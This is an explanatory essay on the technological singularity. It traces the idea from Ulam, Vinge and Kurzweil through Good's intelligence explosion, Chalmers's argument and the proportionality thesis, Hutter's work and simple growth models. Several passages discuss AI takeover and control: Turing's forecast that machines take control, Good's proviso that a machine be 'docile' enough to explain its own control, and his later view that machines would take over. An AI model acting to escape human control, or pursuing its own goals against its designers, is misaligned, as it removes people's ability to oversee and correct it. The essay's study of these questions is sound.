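# The technological singularity: what it means, what might follow it, and whether technology has natural limits

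## What does "technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological progress so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) becomes better than people at science and engineering, including the engineering of machines, so the pace of invention no longer depends on human brains. Writers who accept this still disagree about how long the change would take and whether anyone could forecast its results. They also use the word in different senses, some of them incompatible, so two people who both expect "the singularity" may expect quite different things.

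### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the word for the future of technology is one sentence in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and electronic computing. He died in February 1957, and the obituary was written by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

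Later writers have relied heavily on that sentence, but it is weak support. Ulam gives no date for the conversation, does not quote von Neumann directly, and leaves unclear which of them supplied the word. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata. It follows a remark of von Neumann's on a different worry, that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science and turn to other things. Von Neumann's record as a forecaster was also mixed by Ulam's account, since he predicted the Second World War very well but then wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately after it.

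The modern concept comes from Vernor Vinge, a Hugo-winning science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, according to Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes a 2001 interview in which he said he first used "technological singularity" at a scientific panel in 1982. He suggested there that soon after machines reached human-equivalent intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, and the results would be to that extent unknowable. In January 1983 he published a piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

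The *Omni* piece compares the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. As evidence, Vinge cites his own field, saying that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, he said, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

Ten years later Vinge gave the idea its best-known form, in a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, names four routes to an intelligence greater than human:

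- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as one superhuman entity.
- The link between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

A standalone AI is only one of the four routes. Vinge thought that raising human ability through interfaces and networks, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier than building a mind from scratch, because human minds already solve the hardest problems.

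The three routes that involve computers depend on hardware, and Vinge based his forecast largely on how steadily hardware had improved over the preceding decades. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of October 2026, a little over four years of that window remain.

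Vinge uses an analogy from evolution to explain why greater intelligence would change the pace of events. Animals solve new problems little faster than natural selection allows. People can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could run such trials much faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals. They would also create still more intelligent machines, at shorter and shorter intervals. Vinge takes this idea from the British statistician I. J. Good, who predicted such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

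Vinge argued from this that prediction has a limit. Every model people have of history assumes actors of roughly human ability, so at the singularity "our models must be discarded". He distinguished this from von Neumann's idea, which he read as still being about ordinary progress, only more of it. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

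The most quoted dates today come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He derives them from long exponential trends, in which a quantity grows by a constant percentage in each period. Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, which he treats as a late point on a long curve. Vinge thought of the singularity as a sudden break, and asked what would come "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it arrived.

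### What the metaphor borrows from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving well. The usual example is 1/*x*, which equals 10 at *x* = 0.1 and 1,000 at *x* = 0.001, and grows without bound as *x* shrinks towards zero. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. Other singularities are milder. The absolute value of *x* is defined at zero, but its graph has no single slope there, because the slope is −1 on one side and +1 on the other.

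A few mathematical models of growth behave like 1/*x*, where *x* is the time left before a fixed date, and the modelled quantity becomes infinite on that date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Steady exponential growth has no such date. A quantity that doubles every year is enormous after a century, but it is finite on every date, and no year on the curve differs in kind from the one before. Popular writing often conflates exponential growth with a singularity.

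Ulam's phrase also has a technical meaning. An "essential singularity" is the most erratic type of singularity in the theory of complex functions. For example, the function *e* raised to the power 1/*z* grows without bound as *z* approaches zero from the positive side, and shrinks to zero as *z* approaches from the negative side. Within any circle around zero, however small, it takes every complex value except zero itself, infinitely many times. An observer close to such a point could infer almost nothing about what comes next without knowing the exact direction of approach. Both Ulam and von Neumann knew the term, and it would have suited their subject, but Ulam may equally have meant "essential" in its everyday sense. His one sentence is not enough to tell which he meant.

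Vinge compares the technological singularity to a singularity in physics. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that a sufficiently massive star can collapse until the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. At that point, in Stephen Hawking's words, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down." The singularity is surrounded by an event horizon, a boundary from inside which no light or other signal can reach an outside observer. General relativity still works at the horizon, even though outside observers can't see past it, but the theory fails at the singularity itself.

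In the metaphor, the discarded models correspond to a black hole's singularity, and the inability to see beyond a certain point corresponds to its horizon, although Vinge mentioned only the black hole's centre in 1983. When *Wired* asked him in 1995 why he had chosen the word "singularity", he said it was because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", according to the passage that Elon University reproduces.

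Vinge's definition doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. The objection that no real growth curve reaches infinity is sound against some growth models, but it doesn't apply to his claim. The comparison with a black hole's horizon is also misleading in one respect, because that horizon is the same for every outside observer, while a limit on foresight depends on who is looking and when. Vinge himself describes how the limit moved for writers. They had once felt able to imagine anything short of a galactic empire as part of a human future, but by 1993 even empires among the planets were beyond what they could honestly extrapolate.

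### Three meanings that conflict

By the 2000s, "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to separate them. Yudkowsky (2007) identified three schools of thought and distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one in each.

He called Kurzweil's school "accelerating change". Its core claim is that new technology helps create more technology, so change speeds up, while people intuitively expect the next fifty years to bring roughly as much change as the last fifty. Its strong claim is that progress also follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date future inventions, including AI, fairly precisely.

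Vinge's "event horizon" school holds that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that once something improves on them, the future will differ in kind from the past. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrates this by noting that anyone who could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play chess at its level.

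He lists Good and himself as advocates of the "intelligence explosion". Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the argument, this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction: each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process produces minds far beyond human ones before it reaches physical limits. The growth need not be smoothly exponential.

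The core claims are compatible and support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster takes Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the world of 2099. On the event-horizon view, the forecast is worthless because no human can predict what smarter minds will do. On the intelligence-explosion view, it greatly underestimates the pace of progress, because the researchers after that point would think at the speed of transistors and the old doubling time would no longer apply. The event-horizon and intelligence-explosion views also conflict with each other. Yudkowsky considers it a good bet that people with brain-computer interfaces would use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces, but the strong event-horizon claim rules out predictions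 about minds smarter than the predictor's own.

Absolute unpredictability seems the hardest of the strong claims to defend. A beginner cannot predict which move Deep Blue will make but can predict with great confidence that it will win. Similarly, we can reasonably expect a superhuman engineer to be bound by the conservation of energy. Vinge does not keep to the strong claim either, since his 1993 paper describes minds that exchange thoughts at far higher bandwidth than speech and that copy and merge parts of themselves. It is more defensible to claim that the details become unpredictable while some constraints and broad outcomes remain predictable.

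Yudkowsky also mentions an older definition, from an FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. They used "singularity" for the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He dismissed this as a bare definition, with no argument for why such a moment should matter. Unlike his three schools, though, it includes a slowdown. It describes the midpoint of an S-curve, in which growth starts out exponential, slows, and flattens at a ceiling.

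Several AI executives declared in 2026 that a singularity had begun. The evidence they needed depended on which meaning they intended. A few years of unusually fast progress would be consistent with accelerating change. To establish an intelligence explosion, they would have to show that each generation of AI systems was speeding up AI research by more than the previous one had.

### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

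Three other terms turn up constantly beside "singularity", and news reports sometimes treat them as synonyms.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. AGI could exist without a singularity, which is a period of history rather than a kind of machine. Technology might go on advancing much as before if the AGI cost more to run than the researchers it equalled, or if slow laboratory experiments limited the pace of discovery.

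A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. At a million times human speed, a weakly superhuman mind would live through a subjective year in about half a minute. Speed alone does not produce strong superhumanity. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand subjective years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought that most speculation assumed weak superhumanity, but that strong superhumanity was a better guide to what would follow. In his account, superintelligence causes the singularity. It would not do so automatically, since a superintelligence kept out of research and industry would not change the pace of technology.

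Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help build their more capable successors. It comes in degrees, and an AI that writes part of the next model's code already takes part in it. Yudkowsky compares the loop to nuclear fission, since the chain of improvements dies out if each one leads, on average, to fewer than one further improvement of similar size. Above that threshold, the result is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence as machines design better machines. Vinge's singularity does not strictly need machines to start the process, since one of his four routes is biological.

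### In what sense would it be an endpoint?

People often describe the singularity as the point where technology ends. They can mean at least three things by this, and two of them imply that technology speeds up.

One meaning of "technological singularity" is the end of human-led invention. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, and Vinge made the same point when he described the creative impetus passing out of human hands. Other inventors would continue the work, probably faster than before.

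Another meaning, the closest to Vinge's metaphor, is the end of human foresight. Here too progress continues, but people can no longer forecast it. Vinge expected progress to end only if the singularity did *not* happen. In the alternative he sketched in 1993, single neurons might turn out to compute far more than researchers believed, which would leave the computers of the day as much as ten billion times less powerful than a human brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the growing complexity of chip design, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would own very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". Vinge wrote that this would look like a golden age but would also be an end of progress, much like the one the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in a 1969 book. Stent had said that the development of greater-than-human intelligence would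 invalidate his forecast.

The remaining sense is reaching technological maturity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a state in which a civilisation has developed nearly all the useful technology that is physically possible. Progress then stops because almost nothing important is left to invent. The reasoning behind this idea is the "Technological Completion Conjecture" in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009). It states that if scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease, humanity or its successors will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

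Bostrom uses "technology" very broadly, to include language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors. He is also referring to what a civilisation is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. He argues that the order of research matters little in the long run, because a field that nobody funds today gets easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough.

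Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be consistent with physical law but so difficult that no amount of effort ever produces it. Or some technology might be within reach but never get built, even though research continues. The conjecture could also be true but not apply, because research might stop before the work is complete. A civilisation that went extinct, or settled permanently at some lower level, would stop progressing before it reached maturity. Stent's golden age, as Vinge describes it, is an example.

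The idea of technological maturity is also in tension with the idea that a singularity ends foresight. Bostrom points out that it may be hard to predict where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to predict where she will be after five, because by then she will have arrived. Similarly, the decades after the first superintelligence may be impossible to predict, but researchers can already calculate some of what physical law permits, including the properties of systems that no one yet knows how to build. If the conjecture holds, those calculations describe part of technology's final state, though not how people or machines would choose to use it.

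The conjecture also doesn't give a date. Human researchers working at an ordinary pace might approach technological maturity over many thousands of years without a singularity. Superhuman researchers might get there quickly, as in Yudkowsky's picture of an ascent that continues until it reaches physical limits. Greater intelligence would change how soon technology reached its limits, but not the limits themselves, which depend on physics.

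## Why might superhuman machines set off runaway progress?

The main argument for expecting a singularity is that machines better than people at designing machines would start a chain of improvements that needed no further human help. I. J. Good published it in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers set out its premises explicitly in 2010. Its weak point is the assumption that each gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in the ability to design intelligence, for which neither Good nor Chalmers has much evidence.

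### Good's argument

Good had broken German codes with the mathematician Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and had helped to build and run early electronic computers there. Both men later wrote about machines that would overtake people. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control. It traces the mechanism of the explosion to something Good wrote in 1959.

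The best-known version comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
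4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 4 follows from step 3 only with an additional argument, which Chalmers supplies. If a machine is better than people at designing machines, it can design a better one than any person could. People designed the first such machine, so that machine can design one better than itself. The same reasoning has to apply to the second machine, the third, and so on.

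Good's definition also compares the machine with a single person, but large teams design real computers. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still fall short of a company that employs thousands of them.

The argument assumes that someone can build the first machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that, for double the cost, the same machine could be ultraintelligent (Barrat, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*). He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). No one did, but that counts against his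 sense of timing more than against the five steps of the argument.

Barrat points out that people who quote Good almost always leave out the proviso about docility. Chalmers leaves it out too. Yet the whole benefit of the invention depends on this proviso, which is demanding because Good expects the ultraintelligent machine itself to tell people how to control it. The machine would have to be cooperative before they had any reliable way of making it so. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, which reproduces the passage in full, Good then remarked that it was curious how seldom this point was made outside science fiction.

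### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He distinguishes three levels of machine:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

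His argument then runs as follows:

1. There will be AI, before long and absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long and absent defeaters.

Chalmers calls the first three the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", which he loosely describes as within centuries. He chose these periods to be cautious. He thinks "within years" would be a reasonable reading of "soon after", and notes that some people would say "within days" for the last step.

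Chalmers estimated in 2010 that human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, although he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Vinge had based his dates on hardware, but Chalmers thought software was the bottleneck and hardware trends were a poor guide.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war could be one, and so could a decision to halt research. A broader definition, such as "anything that prevents a singularity", would make the conclusion nearly empty. If AI+ systems tried to build better successors but lacked the ability, the amplification premise would be false, and their failure would not count as a defeater.

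Chalmers has two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. Some philosophers hold that a simulated brain would lack consciousness or understanding. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The physicist Roger Penrose and others deny that the brain works like an ordinary computer. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could use whatever physical processes the brain uses. He concedes that the premise could fail if something non-physical helps drive human behaviour, but sees little evidence for that.

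His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

The evolutionary argument held up less well in the debate that followed. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper, gathered 26 contributions to a symposium on it, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had objected that intelligence might evolve on very few planets. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, so human existence is poor evidence that the process is easy to repeat. They added that intelligence seems to have evolved separately in octopuses, which does count as evidence, and Chalmers agreed. He nevertheless gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on brain simulation. He answered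 the worry that brains are too complex to simulate with what he called seat-of-the-pants estimates, allowing until the end of this century for single cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

The extension premise depends on how people first reach AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has the same limitation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Learning algorithms, artificial evolution and ordinary programs are usually extendible. Chalmers also expects that simulated brains, running fast or in large numbers, would help people find an extendible method. Brain simulation is therefore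 his strongest support for the claim that AI is possible, but progress beyond it requires another technique.

### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise describes Good's explosion. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. He assumes that, absent defeaters, each system creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ. If that holds at every step, the series eventually passes any level of intelligence, including superintelligence.

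The assumption depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design must be 10% more intelligent than the best its designer could design. This is stronger than the claim that smarter machines are better designers. Each machine could be a better designer than the last and still never lead to a superintelligence, because the gains could shrink at every step.

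Chalmers illustrates how the thesis might fail with an example in which the gains in intelligence shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. In the table below, the first designer has an intelligence of 100. The middle column shows each generation's intelligence if every gain is 10%, and the last column shows it if each gain is half the one before.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … |
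|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 4 | 146.4 | 119.9 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

If each generation gains 10%, the machines pass 100 times the starting level in the 49th generation. If the gain starts at 10% but halves each time, the series never ends and every machine is still more intelligent than its maker, but none reaches 22% above the starting level. The gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to only 20%, and compounding adds a little over one percentage point.

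Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling. If the first generation gained 10%, and later ones gained a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, the sum of the gains would have no limit, and neither would intelligence. But intelligence would take more than 600 generations to double, which is too slow to call an explosion. A practical runaway needs gains that do not shrink much over the relevant range.

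Drew McDermott, an AI researcher and one of the firmest sceptics in the symposium, objected that if the increases shrink exponentially, their total approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument rules this out because it specifies a minimum gain of δ at every step. He is right about the logic, but this doesn't settle much, because McDermott doubts that there is a minimum gain, and assuming one gives no reason to believe in it.

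Chalmers expects a 10% gain in intelligence to lead to many breakthroughs, and so to a next gain of more than 10%, because small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. His example is Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing of importance. He also thinks a designer is unlikely to get stuck where every small change makes things worse, because it can look for a promising design that is very different and switch straight to it.

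The Turing example supports the idea of runaway progress less than it seems to. Nobody has shown that Turing was only slightly more capable than average in the relevant sense, and he could draw on a century of mathematics and engineering. Runaway progress also requires designers who can build better designers than themselves. The computer was not a better designer than Turing, and history has no clear case of anyone building one.

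A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences made the same point with a parody, which defines a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, but nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to train the first superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain eventually limits all of them. A defender of Good has to show that designing AI is different in these respects. It may be, since engineers can give a machine, but not a pupil, more memory or a new architecture. That removes the limit set by the brain, but it does not show that gains stay proportionate.

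Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, provided that people can build an AI+ of that type and that gains of δ continue for as many generations as superintelligence requires. By 2012 he thought the argument's success might depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. Whether the returns to research shrink is an empirical question, and neither of his papers measures them.

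### Faster thinking and better thinking

Vinge's distinction between a faster mind and a better one matters because each supports a different argument for runaway progress. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made the argument from speed in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by its designers, and that human-level AI systems become the designers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, then three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so speed would double infinitely many times in that period if physics allowed it.

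The speed argument uses the same kind of halving series as the argument about diminishing returns, with the opposite result. Each generation takes half as long to arrive as the one before, so endless generations fit into a finite time, whereas halving the gain from each generation keeps the total improvement finite no matter how many follow.

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so either could explode without the other. He thinks they work particularly well together, and that a limited rise in intelligence with a large rise in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. In his reply to McDermott, he imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such a being would be far beyond any human, even if it reasoned no better than those geniuses.

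In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) asks who would be able to tell that intelligence had exploded. He imagines a society of software minds that live in a virtual world and keep getting more computing power. He compares what these "insiders" would experience with what biological humans would observe from outside.

The effect on the insiders depends on how their society uses the extra power. If it speeds up minds and their virtual surroundings equally, the insiders notice nothing unless they can see the outside world, which would seem to slow down. If the acceleration were fast enough, they could live through an endless future in a finite time on human clocks. Hutter notes that this is the reverse of a fall into a black hole, where the astronaut reaches the singularity in a finite time by her own watch while distant observers see her slow down forever.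 If the society runs more minds instead, no single mind gets cleverer. The society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter doubts that this would continue without limit.

At first the outsiders see the insiders speed up. For a while they can record events and study them in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Later their instruments become too slow to measure anything but rough statistical or thermal properties. Even a perfect record might not help, because efficient minds would compress their data, and maximally compressed data looks like random noise. This is an "inward" explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers. In an "outward" explosion, the computers spread and use up more and more matter. The outsiders would then compete with them for resources and would probably have to flee.

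Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable to both insiders and outsiders. Chalmers is more inclined to think people would notice. The acceleration would probably be uneven, so insiders could compare fast processes with slow ones, and better algorithms would change what they could do as well as how quickly they did it. Even an inward explosion would probably have effects outside, and this matters most for the technological singularity because people who couldn't follow the machines' reasoning would still notice a new drug or a new weapon.

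Speed also helps less when a mind has to wait for information. An AI chemist that thought a million times faster than a human would still have to wait for reactions to finish. Hutter considers an agent that speeds up while its environment runs at the same speed as before. The agent can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it gets fewer observations for each hour of its own time. There may be a limit to how much it can learn from limited data, however long it thinks.

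Conscious Entities' *It’s not Intelligence* (2016), a post on a philosophy of mind blog, questions whether faster computing would speed up human-style thinking at all. Computers are far faster than people at simple calculations, such as the constant small corrections that keep an unstable aircraft level. The post argues that assuming the same about human-style problem-solving begs the question, and that neurons may already be close to a natural optimum. It also treats inventiveness as separate from speed. But a program that already solved problems as well as a person would give the same answers sooner on a faster computer. The objection is stronger against the forecast that faster hardware will produce such a program.

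Good expected computers to have perhaps a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to do a huge number of things in parallel.

Intelligence might also have an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, a player can learn a perfect strategy, after which extra intelligence doesn't help. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no one can compute it in practice. Hutter extends this idea to intelligence in general, which he defines as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On his mathematical measure, every agent scores between zero and one, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No real computer can run AIXI, but machines could get closer and closer to it.

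An upper limit on intelligence would rule out infinite intelligence, but it would rule out superintelligence only if people were already near that limit. Hutter doubts that they are, though he admits he can't exclude it. Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had only recently happened to reach the limit.

### Does intelligence have a single scale?

All of this assumes that one system can be more intelligent than another by some amount. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science, attacked this assumption after hearing Chalmers present an early version of the argument in 2009. On his blog, Rationally Speaking, he complained that Chalmers had not defined AI, AI+ or AI++ and gave no positive reasons for his premises. He also thought that "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to a claim that something is true unless proven false. Most seriously, he objected that intelligence is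 notoriously hard to define and even harder to measure, although the argument needs a measure to distinguish AI, AI+ and AI++.

The published paper deals with the first three complaints by defining the levels, arguing for each premise and restricting what counts as a defeater. Chalmers answers the fourth by replacing intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself. People can create systems with more G than they have, and among the later systems, any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity people care about, and a large enough increase in G can always produce more of it. If both conditions hold and no defeater intervenes, G explodes and H rises with it. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

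This removes the need for a single scale, but it makes the conclusion narrower. An explosion in programming ability would not by itself imply skill in biology, diplomacy or war. Someone would have to establish each connection separately, and Chalmers accepts that how far these connections extend is an open question. He thinks the link to science is more plausible than the link to happiness. He also suggests that a weak connection might be enough, because a machine that was bad at a task might still be good at designing another machine to do it.

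Whether intelligence appears to explode also depends on the scale used to measure it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence rises steadily towards a perfect score of 1. Converting the score *I* to 1/(1 − *I*) makes it rise towards infinity, although the program plays exactly as before. A logarithmic scale can instead make a dramatic rise look slow. Chalmers therefore requires a scale that roughly matches ordinary judgements of intelligence, but these are vague, especially about minds unlike any that people have met. Measuring results, such as the number of working drugs a system discovers in a year, avoids some of this vagueness.

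Other commentators objected to the idea of intelligence in different ways, and Chalmers had a short answer for most of them:

- The philosopher Daniel Dennett said that any measure people devised would be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.
- Three contributors thought that AI would leave out understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that designers could include them, and that systems with more understanding could then design systems with more still.
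- Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, argued that ordinary computers can't create machines that compute what they themselves cannot. Chalmers replied that superintelligence needn't involve such machines, because even if human minds are ordinary computers, there is a huge range of ability within that class, from mice to Einstein.

The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because average IQ scores were already rising by about three points a decade and human culture was developing too. Chalmers answered that at this rate people would gain 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but would be nowhere near AI++.

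### What could stop machines that were able to continue?

Even if the proportionality thesis holds, circumstances such as war, accidents or shortages might interrupt the series, and so might choices. Chalmers calls these situational and motivational defeaters. He points out that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of a resource such as energy. But he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, which could also find new ones.

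The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that if we live in a simulation, our creators will predictably destroy us before we can build an AI++ that threatens them. According to Chalmers, he started from Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that if superintelligent beings are common, they will probably run so many simulated worlds that most minds like ours live in one. Chalmers replies that our creators would probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the final statistics. An unwatched world would have little opportunity to influence them, so they would have little reason to shut it down. Prinz also suggested that humanity might destroy itself first through disease, environmental damage or weapons.

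Chalmers replies "perhaps so, perhaps not", and is content with a conclusion that holds only if there are no defeaters. This is consistent, but it means the argument predicts little. Someone could accept every premise and still think a singularity unlikely because they expected a catastrophe first. Forecasting a singularity would also require the probability of each defeater, and the argument doesn't provide any.

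Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. Hutter agrees that disinclination is the most likely obstacle, but does not think it is very likely. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might ban it. AI+ systems might also refuse to create successors, because their designers made them reluctant or because they realised that more capable machines would not be in their interest.

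Someone who expects a singularity could answer that runaway progress requires only one AI+ with a strong goal of creating better ones. Chalmers thinks this may be correct if that system comes first. If other AI+ systems already exist, they might be able to stop it.

Chalmers discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power developed them first. Good had come to a similar view. He began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

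## What kind of growth would run away?

Good and Chalmers count generations of machines in their arguments, not years. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations. That would take 49 years if engineers finished one generation a year, and less than a year if machines finished one a week. To predict a date, a modeller has to assume how the speed of progress depends on the level already reached, and how long each cycle of improvement takes. Small changes to either assumption can turn ordinary growth into a curve that reaches infinity.

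### The growth law

Most models start from one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ

Here *A* is the capability of AI systems on some scale, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *p* sets how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. Doubling capability doubles the speed of progress if *p* is 1, less than doubles it if *p* is below 1, and more than doubles it if *p* is above 1.

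Suppose *A* starts at 1, *k* is 1 per year, and *t* is the time in years. Then *p* = 0.5 gives *A* = (1 + *t*/2)², *p* = 1 gives *A* = *e*ᵗ, and *p* = 2 gives *A* = 1/(1 − *t*).

| Time | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 years | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 years | 36 | 22,026 | – |

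The difference comes from how long each doubling takes. With *p* = 1, every doubling takes about eight months. With *p* = 0.5, each one takes 41% longer than the one before. With *p* = 2, each one takes half as long as the one before. The first takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year.

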